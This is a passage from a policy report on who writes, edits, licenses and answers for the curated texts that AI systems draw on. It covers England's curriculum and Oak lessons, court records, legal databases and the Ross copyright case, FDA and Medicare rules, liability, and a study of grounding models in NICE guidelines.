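For about a year, then, the new curriculum will be published but not yet compulsory, and schools will still have to teach the older one. An assistant that retrieves only the newest text would mislead a teacher planning next week's lesson. In *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, the government describes the new curriculum as the first "digital and machine-readable" one, and it has already published a prototype, *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026). That format should make it easier to label each version with its dates, if someone takes on the task.

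### Who controls Oak's lessons

The curriculum sets out what to teach but doesn't contain lessons. Aila draws on lessons from Oak National Academy, which began as an emergency service in the pandemic and became a public body sponsored by the education department in September 2022. Its *Framework Document* describes Oak as "strategically aligned with, but operationally independent from" government.

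The department may not prescribe or approve the content of Oak's lessons, and schools don't have to use them, but the department has much more influence over who runs Oak. The education secretary is the company's sole member and appoints up to five directors. The board chooses up to four more, who need the education secretary's approval, as does the chief executive, who also sits on the board. A full board has eleven seats, and under those rules the finance chief's is the only one that the education secretary doesn't fill or approve.

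The Department for Education also sets Oak's priorities each year in a letter to the chair. Its 2024 letter, *Oak National Academy*, listed the work the department wanted that year and the measures it would use to judge the result. The department also controls Oak's funding, and gave it £22.8 million for 2026–27, as Lucas (2026) reports in *Ian Bauckham to stand down as Oak chair*. Bauckham had chaired Oak while he was also chief regulator of England's exams. The department named Tom Campbell, who runs a chain of 38 schools, to replace him from 9 October 2026.

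One commitment in the framework comes close to deciding content. Oak's materials must be in line with "knowledge-rich curriculum principles", which put carefully ordered facts and concepts at the centre of teaching. Ministers can't alter individual lessons, but they have agreed in a founding document what sort of lessons Oak will produce. Many teachers support this approach and others dispute it.

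Oak hires "curriculum partners", including school trusts, subject associations, charities, publishers and universities, to write most of its lessons. It also recruits groups of subject experts through an open process to advise on quality. The Department for Education's *Independent Review of Oak National Academy* (2025), led by Lara Newman, the head of another public body, found that Oak had at first underestimated how much checking it would need to do in-house. It also found that Oak credits the partner only at the end of a lesson's slides and in the licensing information. A teacher who wants to know who wrote a lesson may well miss the credit, and an AI tool that stores only the lesson's main fields could lose it.

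Oak can edit a lesson without a consultation or a minister's signature, and its chief executive must make sure that it has a working complaints procedure. Replacing the whole collection took much longer. Oak released the first new subjects in full by September 2024 and was due to finish the rest in autumn 2025, three years after it became a public body. A corpus that relies on licensed text can also lose material for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Department for Education's *Market Impact Assessment* (2025) records that 34% of Oak's lessons and resources came down from September 2022 because licences with some of the original partners had ended. Several partners chose to leave when Oak joined the government.

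### The publishers' challenge

Commercial publishers sell lessons that compete with Oak's free ones. In November 2022 the British Educational Suppliers Association (BESA), the Publishers Association and the Society of Authors began a legal challenge to the decision to set Oak up as a public body. They argued that it posed an "existential risk" to their industry and amounted to an unlawful subsidy. A judge let the case go ahead in 2023. Schools Week reported that the judge thought it arguable that Oak counts as an "economic actor", which bears on whether subsidy law applies to a body that gives its product away.

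The parties put the case on hold to negotiate in the week it was due to go to trial in 2024, according to Schools Week's *Oak National Academy judicial review put on hold*. In September 2025 the department published its market assessment alongside Newman's review. The department judged that Oak had had a "modest impact" at home, where it had probably led publishers to invest less, and a limited impact abroad. It estimated the domestic market for curriculum resources at £190–200 million a year and said it was too early to assess Aila.

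The evidence on harm is hard to interpret. The market had begun to shrink before Oak changed status, and only 12% of teachers in a government survey had used Oak's resources to plan lessons in 2023/24. But most of the new lessons came out after that. Schools Week's *Oak National Academy judicial review restarts as talks fail* gives 182,775 teacher users between July 2024 and February 2025, up 206% on a year earlier. The department expected the effect to grow. It was assessing the consequences of its own decision while defending that decision in court, and it redacted many of the commercial figures, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

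The claimants resumed the case within days. BESA's *Update on Oak National Academy* (2026) announced that in February 2026 the High Court had allowed them to add a complaint that the government failed to consult before fixing Oak's remit in 2022. The court also agreed to hear evidence from the National Education Union, which objects to Oak because it fears that standard lessons weaken teachers' professional judgement. The union expects AI lesson planning to make this worse. BESA complains of a further conflict of interest, since the government now wants Oak both to advise on the new national curriculum and to host it.

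The hearing took place in November 2026, almost four years after the challenge began. *Publishers 'misled' over DfE's rationale for Oak quango* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the court heard the government had "misled" publishers about its reasons ("quango" is British slang for a public body at arm's length from ministers). No judgment had appeared by early December. A ruling for the publishers could force the government to reconsider what Oak may produce, though it wouldn't make any lesson inaccurate. If Oak wins and publishers keep cutting investment, teachers in England and their AI tools will probably have fewer independent lessons to compare with the official ones.

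Kenney (2026) reports in *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* that publishers say Oak built its AI tool with copyrighted material they had lent during the pandemic. Oak replies that the Publishers Association hasn't identified any specific material.

### Textbooks by vote in Texas

In Texas, elected politicians vote on teaching materials. The State Board of Education has fifteen members, each elected from a district, and it sets the state's curriculum standards. Under a 2023 law, the Texas Education Agency, whose head the governor appoints, recruits reviewers to score textbooks and lesson packages against criteria that the board has approved. The public can comment, and the board then approves or rejects each product. School districts may buy rejected or unreviewed materials, but they get extra money per pupil for approved ones.

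The agency also commissions its own lessons, called Bluebonnet Learning. The board gave them the state's endorsement by 8 votes to 7 in November 2024, after a dispute about how heavily the reading lessons for young children drew on the Bible. England's arrangement avoids such votes on the content of lessons, but a parent who dislikes an Oak lesson can vote out only the government.

Corrections in Texas don't always go through the board. In October 2015 Roni Dean-Burren, a mother near Houston, posted online a caption from her son's geography textbook that described enslaved Africans as "workers" brought to American plantations. McGraw-Hill, the publisher, promised within days to rewrite it. The company could change the digital edition almost at once, but schools with printed copies had to wait for stickers or replacements. An AI system that copies a text into its own database similarly keeps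 the old wording until someone updates the copy.

### Who publishes the law

Legislators and judges write the law, but other people usually prepare the copy that a lawyer or an AI system reads. In the United Kingdom, the National Archives runs the official websites for statutes and court judgments.

Its editors update the text of each statute with the changes made by later ones. Every page carries a warning that revised legislation "may not be fully up to date". The page for section 96 of the Education Act, for example, was marked as checked to 16 June 2026 and included an amendment from that April. The binding law is whatever Parliament enacted, so an editor's delay can make the website wrong without changing anyone's legal duties.

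The same gap exists in the United States. An office of the House of Representatives arranges federal statutes by subject in the United States Code. Congress has re-enacted some parts of the Code as law, but the rest is only evidence of the law, and the original acts prevail if the two differ. In 1952 the Code's editors left out a provision that let banks in small towns sell insurance, because misplaced quotation marks in an earlier act led them to believe that Congress had repealed it in 1918. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 1993 that Congress hadn't repealed it, so anyone who relied on the Code alone would have missed a valid law for 41 years.

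Legislators can correct their mistakes only by passing another act, as Congress did four years after it wrote "less" for "more" in the Class Action Fairness Act. A judge's mistake is harder for an outsider to challenge, but the parties can appeal, usually within weeks, and a higher court or a later case may reject the reasoning. Courts can also correct a slip, such as a wrong date, without an appeal.

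Courts often publish a judgment with a summary that has no legal force. Sharp, Newey and Chamberlain (2025) released their judgment in *ALR and others v Chancellor of the Exchequer*, a dispute about tax on private school fees, at 10am on 13 June 2025 by email to the parties and through the National Archives. The High Court's press summary of *R (ALR and others) v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2025) came out at the same time and states that it "does not form part of that judgment". The US Supreme Court prints a similar warning on the syllabus, the staff-written summary that opens each decision. A retrieval system can easily separate this one-sentence warning from the text it applies to.

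### Opinions that changed after release

In *The (Non)Finality of Supreme Court Opinions* (2014), Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus showed that US Supreme Court justices had long revised opinions after releasing them, sometimes years later and usually without telling the public. Most edits fixed spelling or citations, but Lazarus also found changes to facts and legal reasoning. The version released on the day of a decision is provisional. The final text appears in the bound volumes of the *United States Reports*, which can take five years or more to be published.

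Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a Supreme Court opinion in April 2014 that the Environmental Protection Agency had once argued for weighing costs when it set air-quality standards. The agency had argued against weighing costs, in a case where Scalia himself had written the court's opinion. Law professors pointed out the error, which drew wide attention, and the court quietly replaced the passage.

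Some deletions left different versions of an opinion in circulation. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 case that struck down a ban on gay sex, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that Scalia "apparently agrees" with a point about equal protection. Lower-court judges debated the remark. Adam Liptak reported in the *New York Times* in May 2014 that it had later disappeared from the court's website and the main commercial databases but remained in a free archive at Cornell University. Two AI systems using different copies could therefore have quoted the opinion accurately and still disagreed about what it contained.

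Since October 2015, the court has highlighted and dated the changes it makes to recent opinions on its website. In June 2024, Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in an air-pollution case referred several times to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, instead of nitrogen oxides. The court posted a corrected version within about a day. A database copied before the correction would still contain the error.

### Private editors

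Most American lawyers read cases through commercial databases, chiefly Westlaw and Lexis. The databases' editors add headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a case, and sort them by subject. They also run citators, which track how later courts have treated each decision. On Westlaw, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point.

Courts seldom list every case that a ruling undermines, so editors and their software have to judge whether a later decision overrules an earlier one or merely distinguishes it, which means finding the facts too different for the earlier ruling to apply. The flag they attach is only an expert opinion, and two companies can disagree about the same case. It also covers the whole document, even if a court has rejected only one paragraph out of fifty. A system that drops every flagged case would lose a good deal of valid law, while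 one that ignores the flags might cite a rule that is no longer law.

These editors answer to their employers. They can change a headnote or a flag in minutes, and a subscriber who spots a mistake can report it, but no statute gives the subscriber a hearing or requires the company to publish a record of the change. Private companies also draft parts of some official codes, which appear under the state's name. Georgia, for example, hired a division of LexisNexis to write the case notes in its official code, under the supervision of a state commission.

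| Corpus | Who chooses the authors | How the text changes | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE guidelines | NICE, by open advertisement | Evidence review and consultation, often one to two years | Registered organisations comment; courts review the legality |
| NCCN guidelines | Member cancer centres | Panel vote, at least yearly | Anyone can submit evidence; no public appeal |
| ACIP recommendations (ordinary procedure) | US health secretary | Public vote, then the CDC director's decision | Public comment |
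| English national curriculum | Education secretary | Ministerial order after consultation; the current rewrite will take years | Consultees comment; Parliament can annul the order; courts review the legality |
| Oak lessons | Oak, through contracts | Oak edits them directly | Users complain to Oak |
| Texas-approved materials | Publishers or the state agency | Elected board's vote; publishers' corrections | Public comment and elections |
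| Statutes | Voters, by electing legislators | A further act | Voters lobby; courts have limited powers |
| US Supreme Court opinions | President, with the Senate's consent | Later rulings; dated edits online since 2015 | Parties can ask for a rehearing; readers report slips |
| Headnotes and citators | The database company | Editors revise at any time | Subscribers report errors, without a right to a hearing |

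## Who decides which AI systems may or must use a corpus

Editing a guideline affects an AI system's users only if the system uses that guideline. The owner of a text can permit or refuse its use, and a government can reward or require it. These powers often belong to different bodies. NICE, for example, can refuse to let a company put its guidelines into an assistant, but it can't make any hospital's assistant follow them. The US government can require an insurer's software to apply official coverage rules, including some that private contractors wrote.

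### Public bodies that license their texts

Anyone can read NICE's guidelines free online, and people in the UK can reuse much of the text under an open licence, but that licence excludes AI use. To use the guidelines for AI, a developer in any country must submit a request, get NICE's approval and sign an agreement. International users must also pay a fee. The rule covers "AI purposes" in general, so it appears to apply to an assistant that only looks up and quotes guidelines as well as to a model trained on the text.

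NICE can't license everything on its site. It doesn't own the British National Formulary, a handbook of drugs and doses, or Clinical Knowledge Summaries, which many family doctors use, and it only forwards licensing requests to their owners. An assistant that tells a doctor which blood-pressure drug to try first, and at what dose, could therefore need permission from two or three organisations for one answer.

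The UK's National Archives is more generous with court judgments. Its *Open Justice Licence v1.0* lets anyone copy, publish and sell them, even inside a commercial product, provided they acknowledge the source, use the current version and remove any judgment that the archive has withdrawn. But the licence excludes "computational analysis". The archive's *When you need permission* defines this to include any bulk programmatic search to identify, extract or enrich what the judgments contain. A RAG system that searches the whole collection therefore seems to need a separate licence, whereas a person who downloads judgments one at a time does not. It is unclear whether an assistant needs one to fetch a single judgment that a user asked about.

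Applying for a licence is free, and The National Archives rarely refuses one. According to *Find case law licenses*, its reply to a freedom of information request, by April 2025 it had granted 34 five-year "transactional" licences and six one-year licences for research and development, and had refused one application. All applicants fill in the same form, and the archive grants the one-year licence when a use is high-risk but complies with the Ministry of Justice's principles. The licensees include LexisNexis, the University of Oxford and several start-ups. David Quest KC, a barrister, wanted to test how reliably a model answers legal questions when it retrieves extracts from judgments.

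The unsuccessful applicant wanted to use published judgments to tell members of the public, yes or no, whether a named person had a record of serious crime. The National Archives explains in *Transactional and R&D licences* that this could undermine the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act, which lets many people put old convictions behind them. The published judgments are also incomplete, so a "no" would not prove that the person had no such record. The refusal looks sound, but it left an archive choosing which AI products the public may have.

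The archive has less control after it grants a licence. It keeps a register, contacts licensees before their licences expire and emails them when a court has a judgment taken down. Its account of how it monitors compliance doesn't mention testing the answers that licensed systems give.

A parallel scheme now covers data about hearings. On 15 July 2026, HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS, 2026) published its own licence for computational analysis of court and tribunal lists. It designed the licence with the ministry, the National Archives and the judiciary. The Law Gazette reported that developers can get a one-year experimental licence, which bars them from releasing anything to customers, or a three-year licence for commercial products. High-risk proposals qualify only for the experimental licence.

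HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) had already stopped supplying data to one company, Courtsdesk, which helped journalists follow court cases and received the data under a pilot arrangement. In *Law Reporting*, the justice minister Sackman (2026) told Parliament that Courtsdesk had passed data to an AI company without authorisation, including sensitive details of people in criminal cases. Court lists name defendants who may later be acquitted, a reason for control that wouldn't apply to a clinical guideline.

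### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

A private owner can refuse an applicant simply because the applicant is a competitor. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, was building a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judgments. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that Ross asked to license Westlaw content to train the system and that Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, refused.

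Ross then hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, each rated as a "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" answer. The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's model learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. Its output was text from a bank of about ten million judgments, which nobody owns, and included no headnotes.

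Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross's main defence was fair use, which in US law excuses some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. Judge Stephanos Bibas mostly left the dispute for a jury in 2023 but changed his mind in February 2025. He ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and that its use wasn't fair because its product served the same purpose as Westlaw.

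Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026) describes the appeal hearing on 11 June 2026. One judge asked whether Ross had used the headnotes as a "cheat sheet" for judgments it could have analysed itself, or as material for a really different kind of search. Ross argued that headnotes have no market of their own, and that counting lost sales of AI training data as harm would be circular because Thomson Reuters had invented that market. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross was competing directly with Westlaw.

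The Third Circuit federal appeals court upheld Bibas's ruling on 29 September. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) treats the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. The headnotes had "a creative spark", and Ross had used them to become a direct competitor. Ross had advertised against Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

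Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the words would amount to owning the idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to stay under 800 characters where possible, which leaves few accurate ways to state a holding. But two editors could pick different points from the same judgment and give them different amounts of context.

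The decision gives Thomson Reuters no control over the judgments themselves. A rival can still write its own summaries, and language models have probably made that far cheaper than it was when Ross began. But Thomson Reuters keeps exclusive use of a very large stock of expert-written examples, which it has used to train its own AI search. Ross blamed the cost of the lawsuit when it closed in 2021, more than five years before the appeal court ruled.

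### When a private text becomes law

Thomson Reuters employs the people who write its headnotes, but the outcome changes when a legislature is responsible for the notes. Georgia sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal materials, for posting the state's official code online with the LexisNexis case notes. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the state. The majority held that legislators can't own copyright in what they produce as part of their official duties, even if it has no legal force, and that the state commission supervising the notes was effectively an arm of the legislature.

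Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that a citizen who read only the free, unannotated code would not learn that courts had struck down some of its statutes, because only the notes mentioned this. An AI system that retrieved only the unannotated text would have the same problem.

Technical standards raise a harder question, because private organisations write them and governments adopt them later. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a non-profit, pays for its work by selling standards. Legislatures often make a standard binding by naming it in a law without reprinting it. The company UpCodes posts building codes and the standards they incorporate. Anyone with a free account can read them, and paying customers get extra features, including AI tools. ASTM sued UpCodes over ten standards that the 2018 International Building Code incorporates. Philadelphia and other places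 have adopted that code as law.

On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continues, because it thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the reasoning. ASTM writes standards to improve industrial practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them so that people can read the law, which it can't do without copying them. Copying whole standards was reasonable because builders have to comply with whole standards. The effect on ASTM's income was unclear, since the court had "no insight" into how much of that income comes from standards that have become law.

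ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards, but UpCodes still shows the older versions. Those are the right ones for a Philadelphia builder, because the law incorporated those versions. As with England's new curriculum, the newest text won't always be the one in force.

Ross relied heavily on the UpCodes decision, since the same court had made it only months earlier. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that the decision depended on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, and that Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm. The purposes also differed, as UpCodes was publishing rules that people must obey and Ross was building a substitute for a commercial product. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications*, which speaks for copyright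 owners, disputes that UpCodes had a new purpose, arguing that a court shouldn't accept a lofty aim as one when the copy contains the same text. Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* records that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had earlier allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards incorporated into law, but that publication was non-commercial. No final judgment yet protects a company that sells AI tools built on the texts.

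### OpenEvidence's agreements

In American medicine, OpenEvidence has collected permissions from many of the best-known publishers. The company runs an AI service, free for US clinicians, that answers doctors' clinical questions with citations. It announced an agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2025 and another with the JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's family of journals, that June. It later added NCCN's cancer guidelines and material from medical societies.

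The parties have announced these deals without publishing the contracts, so outsiders can't check which rights are exclusive, how long they last or what they cost. A publisher can also sign a non-exclusive deal and then turn down the next applicant. Services without a deal could still cite the abstracts and any free articles, and describe a trial's findings in their own words, because copyright doesn't cover facts. They would have more trouble with details that appear only in the full text, such as which patients the trial excluded.

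Advertising, much of it from drug and device companies, pays for OpenEvidence. Medical journals have carried drug advertisements for well over a century, but doctors are more likely to be choosing a treatment when they ask OpenEvidence about heart failure than when they read a journal. The company says advertisers don't influence its answers. Even so, its income depends on doctors returning to the service and on drug companies wanting to reach them there, and the publishers that license to it gain an indirect interest in that income.

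### Licensing or open access

A custodian that knows who holds its text can tell them when the text changes. The National Archives does this when a court withdraws a judgment, and it can end the licence of anyone who ignores the notice. NICE could do the same for a guideline that turns out to be dangerous. But a custodian can also publish dated versions in an open feed for any developer to follow, and the National Archives already supplies such a feed to its licensees. A licence adds the threat of losing access, which matters only for developers who would otherwise be careless.

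Refusing a licence doesn't stop an AI system from answering. A general assistant without access to NICE's current guideline may well answer from built-in knowledge or an old summary on the web. Its users would get a worse answer because of a rule partly meant to protect accuracy. NICE might reply that an unlicensed answer doesn't carry its name, but a user who asks what NICE recommends will probably take the answer for NICE's advice.

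The need for income justifies restricting use of a corpus better for some custodians than for others. If free copies cut ASTM's sales badly enough, it might write fewer standards, and the UpCodes court accepted that this would harm the public. NICE charges only for international use of its content by AI systems, so it can't defend its domestic licence as a source of income. British taxpayers have also already paid for its guidelines.

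Opponents of licensing worry most about competition. In *Ross*, each side's supporters differed largely in whether they own texts or want to use them. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, whose author joined a brief for Ross, lists publishers, film studios, standards bodies and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, among those who filed for Thomson Reuters. Library associations, the Internet Archive and newer legal research companies filed for Ross. Licensing can treat incumbents and newcomers alike, as when the National Archives gave the same kind of licence to LexisNexis and to tiny start-ups. But it favours incumbents when the owner of the text also sells an AI system, as Thomson Reuters does.

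For law, a further argument is that people who must obey a rule are entitled to read it. More and more of them will read it through an AI system, so a right that covers reading but not machine searching becomes less useful each year. The National Archives' best reply is about privacy. Judgments name victims, witnesses and people with old convictions, and a bulk search can combine scattered mentions into a profile that no reader would have compiled by hand. That justifies restricting searches for people. It is a much weaker reason to restrict a tool that looks for legal principles, and it doesn't apply to statutes or building standards.

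### What the FDA rewards

Permission leaves developers free to ignore a corpus. US medical device law gives them a reason not to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and the maker may then need its clearance or approval before selling it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions escapes if it meets all four of these criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

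1. It isn't meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
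4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the statute. Under the second criterion, a fact about a patient counts as medical information if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to care. A footnote says these sources reflect widely recognised knowledge and are supported by scientific evidence, and it includes peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and authoritative consensus documents among them. Textbooks and reference works from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional organisations can also qualify.

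The 2022 guidance used what doctors and patients normally discuss as a criterion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says this was hard to determine. The new wording gives less weight to these discussions and more to the kinds of documents guideline committees and professional societies produce.

The same phrase affects software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA still holds that a specific treatment instruction fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review. If the program instead uses information it can't trace to accepted sources, the FDA would regulate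 it as a device.

So a developer has a regulatory reason to follow a published guideline rather than a pattern it found in a million patient records. The pattern might be real and useful, but a product built on it risks a slow and expensive review. The compulsion is mild, because peer-reviewed literature includes studies that contradict the guidelines. The footnote doesn't rank accepted sources or explain what to do when a government agency and a professional society disagree. In practice the developer chooses, and the FDA can object later.

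The fourth criterion requires that the doctor be able to check the recommendation. The software should identify its sources, such as a guideline with its date or version, and describe how it reached the recommendation. It must also leave the doctor enough time to check, so a tool for emergencies doesn't qualify. The FDA mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. The law therefore encourages the software to defer to a guideline but requires that the doctor stay free to depart from it. Software that advises patients or carers directly can't use this exemption, however good its sources are, although other FDA policies may spare it from enforcement.

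### Coverage rules that bind insurers' software

Insurers have much less choice in Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans within Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people. They use software to help decide whether a plan will pay for treatment, and a federal rule of April 2023 sets the criteria they must apply. According to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, these are Medicare's statutes and regulations, national coverage determinations and the local determinations for the plan's area. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, writes the national determinations, and private contractors write the local ones.

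A plan may add its own criteria only where the official ones aren't fully established. According to McDermott's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More*, the plan must publish these extra criteria and draw them from up-to-date clinical research or from treatment guidelines that are in wide use. A guideline that a professional society wrote as advice can therefore become a reason to refuse payment. The requirement to make criteria public is also in tension with licensing, since many insurers buy their criteria from commercial vendors.

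The plan must still consider the patient's medical history and her doctor's recommendations, and it can't use an algorithm alone to deny a hospital admission. Software may check a case against the published criteria but may not replace them with its own prediction, even if that prediction is accurate on average. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it cut off payment for nursing care based on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need such care. UnitedHealth says that the program doesn't make coverage decisions.

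An AI system may also have to use a corpus because its customers must follow it. Many schools must teach England's national curriculum, so a lesson planner such as Aila would have few users if it ignored the curriculum, even though no law requires Aila to follow it.

### China's government models

In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, issued guidelines for the use of large AI models in public administration. The models help officials draft documents and answer citizens' questions about subjects like permits and benefits. The guidelines call for authoritative knowledge bases for the models to draw on and safeguards against invented answers. They describe the models as assistants to officials, who remain responsible for decisions.

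They also discourage duplication. County governments should, in principle, reuse the computing power and models that higher levels of government provide. Reuse saves money and spares small counties from building unreliable systems, but an error in a shared knowledge base could reach many counties on the same day.

Here the Chinese state writes the official text, decides which departments may use it and tells them to do so. In the United States, CMS also writes national coverage determinations and requires insurers to apply them. This arrangement is hardly objectionable for questions about the government's own rules, because a ministry's regulation on permits is the binding text. It becomes riskier when an official knowledge base also covers facts that government rules don't determine, such as whether a local water supply is safe to drink.

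### Who answers for a wrong entry

Custodians usually try to exclude liability for errors in their sources, such as a wrong dose in a guideline that an assistant repeats unchanged and a doctor then prescribes. NICE accepts no liability for the use of its content in other people's products. The Open Justice Licence excludes liability for errors and omissions in judgments, and doesn't guarantee that the archive will continue to supply them.

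American courts have long protected publishers of ordinary books from this kind of claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate a poisonous mushroom, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher wasn't liable, because product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, and because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

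The same court had treated aeronautical charts differently. In 1973 a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew was using a landing chart from Jeppesen, a commercial publisher. Jeppesen argued that it had accurately reproduced the government's landing procedure and that the procedure was at fault. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) the court still upheld a jury's verdict against the company, because Jeppesen had turned the government's text into its own product. *Winter* later compared such charts to a compass.

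An AI assistant resembles the encyclopedia in producing prose that a reader can doubt, and the chart in converting an official text into a specific answer for someone about to act. If courts follow *Brocklesby*, a developer couldn't escape liability by showing that its system followed the source faithfully. A federal judge in Florida took a middle position in May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide after he used Character.AI's chatbots. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas or expressions in it. Under that distinction, a wrong dose copied from a guideline looks like expression, while a failure to load the corrected version looks more like a defect in the app.

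The European Union makes a similar distinction. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. But the preamble says that information is not a product. An injured patient could therefore have a claim under the directive against the maker of a defective assistant, but not against the publisher of the guideline. Courts will have to decide whether an assistant is defective when it works as its maker intended but the guideline is wrong.

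Organisations that deploy an assistant have a weaker defence when the source was right and the assistant misreported it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the policy on the airline's web page did not allow this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

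That often leaves the professional responsible for an error. NICE says that its guidelines don't override a clinician's responsibility to make decisions that suit the individual patient, and an English court would treat compliance with one as evidence, but not proof, of good care. The FDA's fourth criterion has a similar effect in the United States, where the software is exempt from device regulation on the assumption that the doctor can check it. Holding the doctor responsible is fair if she could have spotted the error, such as a dose ten times the usual one, but much less fair if the error was in a part of the evidence review where only the committee could have found it. Making NICE pay for such errors would compensate patients, but it might also make committees write vaguer guidelines or lead NICE to license its text to fewer developers. It would probably be better to hold developers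 responsible for outdated copies and misreadings, and custodians responsible for errors they knew about and didn't correct.

When the use of a corpus is compulsory, it falls to the custodian to deal with errors in it. If a Medicare Advantage plan refuses treatment because of a mistaken national coverage determination, the patient can appeal, but the determination binds both the plan and the officials who hear ordinary appeals. She must challenge the determination itself separately, before an appeals board in the US health department. If she wins, Medicare must reconsider her claim without the faulty determination, but the board can't award her damages for the treatment she missed.

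## How often curated sources are right, silent, out of date or wrong

The harm done by errors in texts that AI systems must defer to depends on how often those texts are wrong, and few custodians publish an error rate. Researchers have more often measured whether a model gives better answers when it is given a corpus, which is easier to test. It usually does, but how much better depends heavily on what counts as a good answer.

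### Grounding in NICE's guidelines

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system on 300 NICE guidelines, which average about 9,600 words each. The system split the guidelines into 10,195 passages, searched them by keyword and by embedding, and gave the ten best matches to a language model. They prompted the model to use only these passages, and to reply that it had found no relevant guideline if the passages didn't help.

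In tests on 7,901 questions, the search ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time. These questions were probably easier to match than a busy doctor's, because a language model had written each one from the passage that answered it.

The team then compiled 70 questions and answers by hand and had another language model score each system's answers for faithfulness. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34.8% without retrieval and 99.5% with it. GPT-4.1 rose from 59.6% to 99.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.9% to 99.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 88.3% when it could search NICE's public website but not the team's database, so about three-quarters of its gain came from access to NICE's text.

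Seven NHS clinicians also rated the answers of two models that used retrieval, since an unfaithful answer can still be true. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini 96.6%, and the clinicians found no answer completely wrong. But on average each clinician judged one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of o4-mini's unsafe, usually because a detail was missing, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. The faithfulness score can't detect such omissions, because every statement in the answer may still match the source.

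The clinicians didn't rate any answers written without retrieval, so the study doesn't measure how much retrieval improved accuracy or safety. Lewis and colleagues cite two smaller studies that compared answers with and without it. In one, access to cancer guidelines raised GPT-4's share of correct answers from 57% to 84%. In the other, a system for interpreting hepatitis C guidelines improved from 43% to 99%. They also describe a study of more than 39,000 patient visits at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic operator, where clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. That assistant received summaries of local guidelines, but the study didn't separate their effect from that of the model's own medical knowledge.

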